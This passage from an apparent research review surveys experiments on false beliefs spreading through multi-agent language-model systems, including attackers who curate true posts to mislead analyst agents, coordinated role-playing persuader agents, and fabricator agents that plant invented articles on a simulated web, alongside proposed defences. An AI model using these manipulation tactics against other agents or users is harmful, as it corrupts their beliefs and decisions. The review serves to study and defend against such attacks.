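A reader can judge every post correctly and still be misled, because the false impression comes from how the attackers selected the posts, which none of the posts reveals. If seven posts had reached the reader by chance and all fitted the story, they would be some evidence for it. But the attackers could search 1,814 true posts about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, and their sequences averaged about seven posts. In a pool that large, they could probably find seven that fitted whether the story was true or false, so the selected posts are very little evidence for it.

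Hu and colleagues took posts and rumours from six news events, including a hostage siege in Sydney and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. Five copies of a model, each working alone as a neutral analyst, read the posts and stated what they took to be the main claim. The researchers then asked each copy directly whether it believed the false story, and counted the attack as a success if it said yes.

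The attack's average success rate was 74.4% across eight proprietary models and 70.6% across six with public weights. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The 14 models came from four families (GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek), although the paper describes them as 14 model families.

On the *Charlie Hebdo* claims, the full team of attackers succeeded 77.0% of the time. The rate fell to 69.7% without the Editor, 63.5% without the Director's criticism, and 26.8% when one model did all the work. In this experiment, the collaboration that made the attack more effective was among the attackers, since the analysts never talked to each other.

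The attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts when GPT-4.1-mini was the analyst. Hu and colleagues think that fewer than six posts gave the analyst too little to build a story from, and that more than 15 introduced contradictions.

Several features of the design make the success rates hard to interpret:

- Asking whether a stated claim is true may prompt agreement. Hu and colleagues do not report how often analysts accept the same claims after reading an ordinary selection of true posts, so we can't tell how much the editing added.
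- Some posts were not innocent fragments. In the worked example from Sydney, the false story is that the café held 13 hostages, and the sequence ends by confirming 13. In the Germanwings example, a post supplies the disputed time. An analyst that agrees in such a case is repeating what it read.
- The target stories include rumours that the original collection labels "unverified" as well as false ones. One is that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, which news organisations later widely reported as true. Another, that police in Ferguson were running a smear campaign, is closer to a judgement than to a fact.

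The Merabet example shows that the method can work as intended, but the data do not support claiming a 74% success rate for purely true evidence.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models easier to mislead. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight reasoning model accepted 79.2% of the false stories, compared with 67.1% for a Qwen model of the same size, and asking models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points in two tests. Those two increases are small, and for one of the two models the paper gives the rate without step-by-step reasoning as 77.0% in one place and 74.9% in another, a difference of 2.1 points. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable GPT-4.1 accepted fewer false stories (65.9%) than its mini (72.7%) and nano (85.5%) versions. These results fit the mixed findings on reasoning from the single-model experiments better than they fit a general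 rule that reasoning makes models easier to mislead.

### Judges that read the analysts' reports

In the last step, Hu and colleagues used two methods to decide whether to accept each story based on the analysts' reports. One method accepted a story if at least three of the five analysts did. The other used an AI judge, which read the reports together with the original posts. More than 60% of the false stories were accepted. The judge did slightly better than the vote. In the Ottawa example, it rejected a story that four of the five analysts had accepted.

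Hu and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which the analysts' confident reports make the false story more credible than the raw posts would. They did not test this by comparing the judge's decisions with and without the reports. The posts alone may have misled the judge, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had accepted 76.8% of the false stories when used as an analyst. The experiment does show that five analysts and a judge provide little protection when all six read the same doctored selection of posts. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* appears to describe the same experiment, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence.

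### False accounts that enter an agent's notes

A Mandela effect is a false memory shared by many people, such as the memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. He became president of South Africa and died in 2013. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group can produce a similar false memory in a language model, and whether it survives in the notes the model keeps.

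The experiment used 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks. A model first answered each question alone, then read messages from other agents that all argued for the most plausible wrong option. In the simple version, these agents had no particular roles. In the other version, they played five roles: one proposed the wrong answer, one added invented details, one agreed, one spoke as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

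The model answered either straight away or from memory. For the memory test, it condensed the discussion into a short summary of conclusions, and a new conversation supplied only that summary before asking the question again. The main measure is the share of correct answers that the group overturned:

σ = (questions right alone and wrong afterwards) / (questions right alone)

These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

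| Model | Simple group, straight away | Simple group, from notes | Group with roles, straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 21.5% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

Every model gave up some answers it had got right alone. Unlike MisBelief, this test covers only questions the model could answer, so ignorance can't explain the changes. Assigning roles usually made the group more persuasive, most clearly for Claude 4 Sonnet.

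The models differed greatly in how many false answers they kept in memory. GPT-5 dropped most of them when it had only its notes, and its overall error rate fell to 13.6%, below the 17.6% it had before the discussion. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept nearly all of them. Llama 3.1 8B did worse from its notes than in the discussion, perhaps because a summary keeps the conclusion and leaves out reasons to doubt it. Xu and colleagues attribute the general decline in false answers to memory decay, but a saved summary doesn't decay. A model may have included doubts in its summary or rejected the false conclusion on rereading it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

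The table omits the results for notes taken after a discussion with roles because they contradict each other. For GPT-5, Xu and colleagues report that only 1.7% of correct answers changed. Even if every initially wrong answer stayed wrong, its error rate could then be at most 19.0%, but they report 39.3%. The figures for ten of the 13 models fail the same check. The paper's best-known example of recovery, GPT-5's fall from 31.0% to 1.7%, depends on these results. The results for the simple group pass the check and also support the finding that GPT-5 recovers.

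"Memory" is also a poor description of some of the tasks, which include closing brackets in the right order, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and recommending films. On the general knowledge questions, which come closest to stored facts, the simple group overturned 48% of correct answers on average, and 24% remained wrong when models answered from their notes.

### When a larger group becomes less convincing

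With the simple group, the share of overturned answers for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from about 37% with one other agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. An averaging model with equal weights would predict a similar flattening, since each new agent changes the average by less than the last.

The group with roles, by contrast, had its largest effect at six agents, when it overturned over 63% of correct answers. The effect then fell, and with nine or more agents the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group looks like a conspiracy and makes the model suspicious. This may be true, but the mix of roles and the order of speakers changed along with the number of agents. The ninth agent, for example, was an extra supporter who spoke after the doubter had already given in. A test for suspicion would need to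 keep the mix constant as the group grows, or look for signs of suspicion in the models' reasoning.

The other agents' messages were written in advance, so these agents didn't respond to the tested model, and it could not persuade any of them. The study measures how one agent reacts to a hostile group, whereas Ju and colleagues measured the effect of a single hostile agent on the agents around it.

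### Teaching agents to resist

Xu and colleagues tried to counter the effect with two sets of instructions. "Cognitive anchoring" tells the model to first settle on an answer from its own knowledge and to justify any later change to that answer. "Source scrutiny" tells it to check the conversation for persuasive tactics and to treat overly smooth agreement as a warning sign.

For GPT-4o in the simple group, anchoring reduced the share of overturned answers from 46.0% to 17.8%, and scrutiny reduced it to 26.5%. In the group with roles, anchoring reduced the share from 56.0% to 17.0%, and scrutiny reduced it to 25.2%. Such instructions add almost no overhead, but the measure is biased in their favour because it counts only questions that the model had answered correctly, where keeping the first answer is always right. An agent that always followed its own knowledge would get a perfect score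 even though it would never learn anything from a colleague.

Xu and colleagues saw this danger when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of successful resistance. The training cut the share of answers overturned by the group with roles from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the other agents argued for the correct answer, the trained model abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever the group said.

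Adding training examples in which the group was helpful largely solved the problem. The model then lost 21.5% of its correct answers when the group was misleading and only 1.1% when it was truthful. Xu and colleagues report that their defences reduced the effect by 74.4% on average. The training examples came from the same kind of staged discussion as the test, so a differently organised attack might still work on a model trained this way.

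### Invented things on a searchable web

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, a later study by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), takes up the same idea with agents that do interact. 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* ("Can AI Also Pass On Rumours?", 2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes this study and not the one by Xu and colleagues, although both studies use the name Mandela effect.

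Each group has one fabricator, instructed to promote a false claim, and five honest agents. The agents send messages, keep private notes and search a simulated web. The fabricator publishes articles there, and so does every honest agent that accepts the claim. All 540 claims concern things that do not exist, such as a seventh member of the South Korean pop group IVE. After ten rounds, each honest agent accepts the claim, rejects it or remains uncertain.

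The ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when asked directly, but between 33.7% and 96.0% in the group, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Averaged over three layouts, group acceptance was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. So the vulnerability extends beyond the small models of 2024.

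Some of this acceptance is reasonable, since a model that finds an article about a new band member it has never heard of has no particular reason to doubt it. But four Qwen models also accepted an average of 82.4% of the impossible claims, such as that there is a largest prime number, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible claims.

The comparison with a single reader is unusually clear, because Yu and colleagues switched the sources of information on and off. They did this with Qwen3-8B:

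| What the honest agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Notes only | 6.6% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Conversation and notes | 29.8% |
| Search only | 85.0% |
| Search and conversation | 88.2% |
| Search, conversation and notes | 84.4% |

Conversation did spread false claims, since Qwen3-8B accepted only 4.1% of them when asked directly. But most of the effect came from search, and adding conversation to search changed little. When the same model worked alone and one of its ten search results was a fabricated article, it accepted 88.1% of the claims, which was at least as high as its rate in a group. Whether honest agents also published articles made little difference, which suggests that the fabricator's pages were enough to spread the claims.

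In this simulation every agent could search the same web, so an agent at the edge of the network found the same articles as one at the centre. This probably explains why the layout of the network had little effect on most models' final acceptance of the false fact, whereas a central attacker had a strong effect in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues.

The fabricator's ability seems to matter more. In the main experiment, the fabricator and the honest agents ran the same model. When the honest agents ran Claude Opus 5, acceptance was 10.0% with a Qwen3-8B fabricator and 47.2% with an Opus fabricator in the same layout. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 30.6% and 52.3%. The comparison is inexact because the mixed groups were tested on only 100 of the 540 claims, but it suggests that testing with a weak attacker can make a strong model look safer than it is.

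Agents also acted on the false claims they had accepted. According to 机器之心, for 260 of the claims, the researchers later asked the honest agents for three recommendations in the relevant category. The invented item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of the answers, depending on the model and whether it searched again, and was usually listed first when it appeared.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether agents would keep accepting the claims without the fabricator. They removed it at the fifth of ten rounds, and acceptance in two small models changed by less than one percentage point. The agents could still find the attacker's text, as in the saved chats of Ju and colleagues, so the result reflects the available documents at least as much as the agents' memory. When the researchers left the forged articles in place and added others that refuted them, acceptance in Qwen3-8B fell from 84.4% to 57.1%.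 Sending a correction directly to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8%, still far above the 4.1% measured before the model was exposed to the fabricator.

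## Experiments in which honest agents read false information

An honest agent may be misinformed because it read an outdated guideline or an incorrect web page that the other agents never see. This happens routinely in some designs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), for example, describes a system that gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, so a false document misinforms one agent before the discussion starts.

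Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They compared each debate with a group in which the same number of agents had read the same false passage but never talked to each other, a comparison that most of the attack experiments lacked.

### What a false passage does to one agent

The team built MINT, a collection of 10,278 passages containing false information, from 1,142 existing questions of three kinds. Complex Web Questions (CWQ) require a model to combine facts, ETHICS questions are about whether most people would find an act ethical, and WinoGrande questions require common sense to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plain false fact pointing to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight ways, including as clickbait, a rumour, satire and a conspiracy theory.

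Three open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, answered each question working alone, with and without the plain false fact as "extra information". The false fact lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points on CWQ, 17 to 29 on WinoGrande and 27 to 43 on ETHICS. Meaningless filler, a Wikipedia passage on another topic and a false passage about another question each changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM lost 19 points on ETHICS after reading false passages about other questions. The harm therefore came from what the passage claimed about the question, not its length or distraction.

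Style made little difference in MINT, where no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with the plain false fact. Rewriting made false claims far more convincing in MisBelief, which may be because its rewrites removed whatever clashed with common knowledge, while MINT's mostly changed the tone.

Many of the passages were not very misleading. For example, one question was which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). Its false passage claimed that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which confuses tourists about the codes, but never named another answer. Becker and colleagues therefore had two models judge the passages, and used in the debates only those that both found misleading, which were 98 for CWQ, 114 for ETHICS and 183 for WinoGrande. On ETHICS, these passages lowered a single agent's score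 by 57 to 81 points, while the rest lowered it by 14 to 27, so the debate results apply to unusually effective falsehoods.

The three tasks also test different things. WinoGrande sentences describe invented scenes, and the judges seldom called passages about these scenes false (12% of the time for GLM and 31% for GPT-OSS). An agent that learns something new about an invented scene may be right to change its answer, and the same can be true of a moral judgement. CWQ comes closest to testing whether a model gives up a real fact, and the single agents lost least on it.

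### A vote among agents that never talk

Suppose that an agent without the false passage answers correctly 80% of the time and an agent with it 40% of the time. Three agents, one of them misinformed, answer separately and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, the group is right when both uninformed agents are right, or when one of them and the misinformed agent are:

0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 + 0.128 = 76.8%

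With no misinformed agent, the vote would be right 89.6% of the time. The passage lowers a lone agent's accuracy by 40 percentage points but the group's by only 12.8, even though no agent has corrected another. A group can therefore look robust just because its misinformed agents are outvoted. Outvoting works only while they are in the minority. With two misinformed agents the vote is right 54.4% of the time, and with three 35.2%, which is worse than one misinformed agent alone.

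In Becker and colleagues' matched baseline, the same model answers three separate times, with the false passage in none, one, two or all three prompts, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Only gains over this vote can be attributed to the debate.

Real copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Without false passages, voting was at most 4 points more accurate than a single answer, compared with 9.6 points in the example. The similarity also helps two copies outvote a third that has read a false passage more reliably, because the two usually agree. On ETHICS, the false passage reduced GLM's accuracy from 87% to 23% when it answered once in the debate's task format. When only one of three silent copies had the passage, the accuracy of their vote fell from 89% to 85%.

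### What talking adds

In the debates, three copies of a model spoke in a fixed order for at least three turns. Becker and colleagues then determined the group's answer in two ways. Under voting, the agents voted anonymously on the final answers, and a tie led to another turn. Under what they call consensus, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's, even if the others disagreed.

The table gives the accuracy of debates under voting minus that of the silent vote, in percentage points:

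| Model and task | None misinformed | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CWQ | −2 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Llama, ETHICS | +1 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | −2 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM, CWQ | +2 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM, ETHICS | −1 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| GLM, WinoGrande | +3 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS, CWQ | +2 | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | +2 | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | +4 | −6 | +12 | +10 |

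With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on ETHICS it was worse for all three models. Only two of the losses in this setting (Llama on WinoGrande and GPT-OSS on ETHICS) remain significant after correcting for the study's 72 comparisons, so it is safer to say that debate did not help than that it always hurt. On CWQ, the task about real facts, debate and the silent vote did not clearly differ.

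When two or three agents were misinformed, debate usually helped, except for Llama on WinoGrande, with gains of up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. But a debate among three misinformed agents still ended 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed answer.

The change of sign is less mysterious than it looks. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, who studied debate in data cleaning, state that it helps when the probability of rescuing a wrong output exceeds that of destroying a correct one. Let p be the accuracy of the silent vote, r the chance that discussion corrects a wrong group answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

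change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

For GLM on ETHICS, p is 0.85 with one misinformed agent, so debate helps only if r is more than 5.7 times d. With three misinformed agents, p is 0.20, and r need only exceed a quarter of d. Agents that revise their answers equally readily in both cases will therefore lower accuracy in the first and raise it in the second. Yibo Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* that it is hard to keep only the good revisions because a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking it requires knowing whether that answer was right.

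Part of the apparent recovery may come from where the false passage appeared in the prompt. The silent agents received it after the question, under the words "You have the following information", while the debating agents received it as part of their role description. If models are less influenced by a passage in the role description, a fully misinformed debate would do better than the vote even if the discussion had no effect. More votes would not have closed the gap. With fifteen silent answers instead of three, all from misinformed copies, GLM's accuracy on ETHICS was 15%, compared with 44% for the debate. The debates used roughly ten times as many tokens as the three silent answers.

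The decision rule mattered most when one agent was misinformed. On ETHICS, consensus was 15 to 20 points less accurate than the silent vote in that case, because the misinformed agent decided the answer for everyone when it spoke last. With three misinformed agents, consensus did as well as voting or better. An operator could choose the rule based on how many agents had read something false, but can rarely know that number in advance.

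### Why the false answer spreads

A lone misinformed agent might win others over because a document makes it unusually convincing. To test this, Becker and colleagues took uninformed agents that disagreed with another agent in the first turn and measured how often they held that agent's answer in the second. This is their adoption rate:

| Task | Adoption of the misinformed agent's answer | Adoption of another uninformed agent's answer |
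|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 10–32% | 26–39% |
| ETHICS | 20–25% | 48–50% |
| WinoGrande | 18–28% | 44–71% |

Agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer more often than to an uninformed colleague's because the misinformed agent disagreed with them more often, not because it was more persuasive. It disagreed with a given colleague in 50% to 93% of cases, while uninformed agents disagreed with each other in 7% to 39%. On average, each debate had 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed colleague's. It is harder to tell whether the misinformed agent was less persuasive, because an uninformed agent that disagrees is usually right, so the table largely compares false claims with true ones. From the second turn to the third, the gap in persuasiveness was no longer distinguishable from chance.

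Other agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of the time) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). In an earlier set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last, and on CWQ its answer seemed more persuasive than a colleague's by 60 points for Llama and 45 for GPT-OSS. Most of this apparent advantage came from the fixed speaking order.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of speaking last. In the usual form of debate, as *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes it, all agents first answer independently. In these debates, the second speaker saw the first one's answer before giving its own and was told to improve on it. When the first speaker was misinformed, a second speaker that disagreed had therefore already rejected the false claim, and the count of adoptions left out any that accepted it immediately. This may be why the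 result differs from the chat-room attacks, where speaking first worked better than speaking last with two of the three models.

True information often spread more effectively than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on CWQ, where GLM showed none.

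Even so, majorities did not often correct their misinformed members. In WinoGrande debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Uninformed majorities won mainly by outvoting the misinformed agents, so those agents may still hold the false fact when they move on to their next task.

### Mistakes that nobody supplied

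Groups can go wrong in the same way when the error comes from an agent's own reasoning. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, programming and other fields with open models. They analysed the 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer, then compared them with 500 debates that ended correctly.

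At least one mistake occurred in 91% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, and errors in using tools or evidence in just under 40% of both. The two groups differed in what happened after the mistakes. Agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Agreement problems became more common in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers.

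Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because a group that ends with the right answer cannot have kept a fatal error to the end. A language model labelled the debates without being told how they ended, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The study also has no baseline in which agents vote without debating, so it can't show how many of the failed groups would have been right without debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) provides evidence that some would have been. According to Pitre and colleagues' summary of the paper, debate can lower accuracy because agents abandon correct answers after reading their peers' responses.

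Giving these groups better evidence reduced failures more than adding agents did. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

### Teams of programmers with one false fact

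Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), who had earlier planted altered agents in a chat room, reached a more optimistic result. *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* argues that general disagreement helps a team by widening its search for solutions, and that even a false belief about something essential need not ruin the result if the team can reach it another way. The first version of the paper, *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the details for programming.

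Each team had a project manager, three coders and an executor that ran the finished program. The tasks were short Python exercises from a standard test, HumanEval. Ju and colleagues gave one coder a false fact about the language, for instance that the function for removing duplicates from a list is "distinct()" when it is "set()". They did this by changing the coder's weights, using ROME or another editing method called MEND, or by putting the false fact in its context, using a method called IKE. With IKE, the coder is a misinformed agent like those in MINT. These are the success rates:

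| Model used by the team | No false fact | ROME | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 29.9% | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| InternLM 7B | 5.0% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The false fact made almost no difference to the Llama and Qwen teams, a result Ju and colleagues call self-repair. (InternLM solved too few exercises for its results to be very informative.) In one exercise, Qwen teams always used Python's "append()" to extend a list. After one coder received the false fact that the function was called "add()", three of five programs rebuilt the list without calling the function.

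But most programs never needed the fact that was falsified. Even when no false fact was added, 62% of the Qwen teams' programs and 78% of the InternLM teams' didn't use the fact. Adding the false version raised these shares by only 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points. Self-repair may occur, but the teams were robust largely because the false facts were irrelevant to the programs they would have written anyway.

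The evidence that disagreement helps comes from mixed teams. When Ju and colleagues replaced two of the three Llama coders with a Qwen and an InternLM coder, success rose from 30.7% to 46.8%. They attribute the gain to brainstorming between agents with different knowledge. But the new team also had a much better coder. Teams of only Qwen coders solved 71.5% of the exercises, and adding weaker models to a Qwen team slightly lowered its success. The gain could therefore come from recognising and using the Qwen coder's work. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, similarly argues that whether diversity helps or hurts mixed teams in general depends on how well the system selects among the members' outputs.

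### Tasks, baselines or dose

The kind of task explains part of the difference between the two studies. A CWQ question has one answer, while a program can remove duplicates in many ways. In the later version of their paper, Ju and colleagues test this explanation by adding questions whose answers depend on a single chain of facts. False facts substantially reduced success on these questions but still had little effect on programming. This is better evidence than a comparison between separate studies because the same team ran both kinds of task.

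Programming tasks don't always protect agents from false information, though. *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (2025), a study of coding tasks, describes agents that abandon correct answers without further checking when they see that the majority disagrees. Some of its agents had to identify faults in code, where a wrong diagnosis is harder to work around than a misremembered function. The harm from a false fact seems to depend on how many ways there are to reach a correct result without using it.

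The baselines also differ. Ju and colleagues compared each team with the same team without the false fact, which shows how much damage the fact did but not why there was so little. Two of the three coders never received the false fact, and if they had ignored the third and written the program themselves, the success rate could have been the same. In MINT, too, one misinformed agent in three did limited damage, and the silent vote showed that discussion was not the reason. A programming study would need a similar baseline, such as three coders who work separately and a fixed rule for choosing among their programs.

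The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that too many conflicts overwhelm a team. In the Llama teams, Ju and colleagues increased the number of false facts in the one coder from one to five and then ten. When they edited the facts into the coder's weights with ROME, the share of attempts that produced a program fell from 99% to 62%. But ten edits may have damaged the coder's general abilities, which would also lower that share. When they put the ten false facts in the coder's context instead, 97% of attempts still produced a program, and the success rate fell only from 31.2% to 29.1%.

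The two studies also increased exposure to false information in different ways. Becker and colleagues increased the number of agents that had read one falsehood, and the silent vote collapsed once those agents were the majority. Ju and colleagues increased the number of falsehoods held by one coder, who was always in the minority. Neither experiment shows whether a team would still arrive at "set()" if all three coders had learned that the function was called "distinct()".

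## Experiments in which each agent holds only part of the facts

A programming team can do without a fact that one of its coders has wrong. When each agent holds a different part of the evidence, as in the hospital that Wan and colleagues modelled, the group can find the answer only by combining what the agents report. Each agent has to rely on the others' reports, so a false report has much more influence.

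### Hidden profiles

Social psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option and only the pooled facts reveal the right one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives the example of three people choosing between A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four arguments for B and the same one for A. Each person also knows two more arguments for A that nobody else knows. Each person therefore knows three arguments for A and four for B, although the group together knows seven for A.

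Discussion should correct this, but Stasser and Titus expected people to talk mostly about what they all knew already. An argument comes up if at least one person mentions it. If each person mentions each known argument with probability p, an argument that n people know comes up with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, the chance that an argument comes up is 66% if all three people know it and 30% if only one does. On average, the discussion will include 2.6 arguments for B and 2.5 for A. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mainly mention arguments for the option they already prefer, which would shift the balance further towards B.

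In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read the complete profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only two of the eight good points, 18% of 38 groups chose that candidate.

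Discussion made the bias worse, even though the experimenters had warned the students that others might have information they lacked. In the version where everyone's information favoured the same weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with divided information chose the best candidate, but all seven included at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start.

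Later studies confirmed the effect. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review by Lu and colleagues of 65 such studies. The review found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when every member had all of it.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profiles for language model agents. In one of them, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate after heavy rain. They all know that West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, both have shelter ready, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam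 upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

No agent in HiddenBench lies or has false information. The standard instructions don't mention that the agents have different facts.

Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When groups had to pool the facts, only 30.1% of agents chose correctly after the discussion. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did no better after the discussion than before. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with one agent's share of them. This selection guarantees a gap between full and partial information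 before the discussion, but the discussion could still have closed it.

People benefited somewhat more from discussion than GPT-4.1 did. On three of the tasks, 12.5% of human participants chose correctly before a 15-minute group chat and 38.5% did afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed 54% of the gap between having some of the facts and having all of them for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

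### Why the decisive facts stay unspoken

A group can fail because its members don't mention the decisive facts or because they don't understand what the facts imply. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could usually combine the facts once they had read them.

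Asking agents to share their facts worked less well than forcing them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents' scores rose from just over 20% to 36.7% when their instructions mentioned that others might know different things, and to 46.7% when the instructions told them to share everything. Weaker models tended to agree on East Town before the decisive facts came up, while stronger ones noticed when a colleague's fact was new to them and asked for more.

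The instruction to keep each reply to one or two sentences may have contributed to the problem, but agents can share a lot in short messages if they know what to include. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

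Both sets of gains are probably overstated, because the starting figures are oddly low. Without help, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on these 18 tasks but 55.0% on all 65, and chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the difference. Forced disclosure would still be a clear improvement on 55.0%, and the short procedure would be a more modest one.

Adding a dissenter had opposite effects on different models. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree with the others raised accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that forced disagreement can delay a hasty consensus but disrupts a group that already shares its facts.

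Larger groups also tended to gain less from discussion, although groups of six gained more than groups of five. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents, 25.0 with four, and only 0.6 with seven. Each group size had different tasks, with only five tasks for each of the larger sizes, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the decline.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical reason why adding agents may bring little benefit. If q_i is the weight that agent i's initial information has in the group's final estimate, the group is as accurate as

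N = 1 / Σ_i q_i²

independent agents with equal weight. For a hundred agents with equal weight, N is 100. If one agent has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, N is about 4. Liu and colleagues prove that when agents pay attention almost entirely to the most influential source, N can stay at eight or below however large the group is. In their experiments, however, the software controls how many colleagues' messages each agent sees. The results therefore show what narrow attention does to a group, but not how narrow a model's attention is when it can read everything.

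### Sharing conclusions instead of facts

Agents that talk freely can still leave out facts the others need if they report only their conclusions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, whichever type it saw. Averaging their estimates still gives 50%, no matter how many times they repeat it. If the agents tell each other the types instead, they immediately know whether the connectors match.

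Chu and Shen tested two Qwen models and one Gemma model on 60 combinations of orders and products. Combining the agents' probabilities by a formula gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final agent gave it in all 60. The Qwen agents' own probabilities were exactly right, so their errors came entirely from information the probabilities left out.

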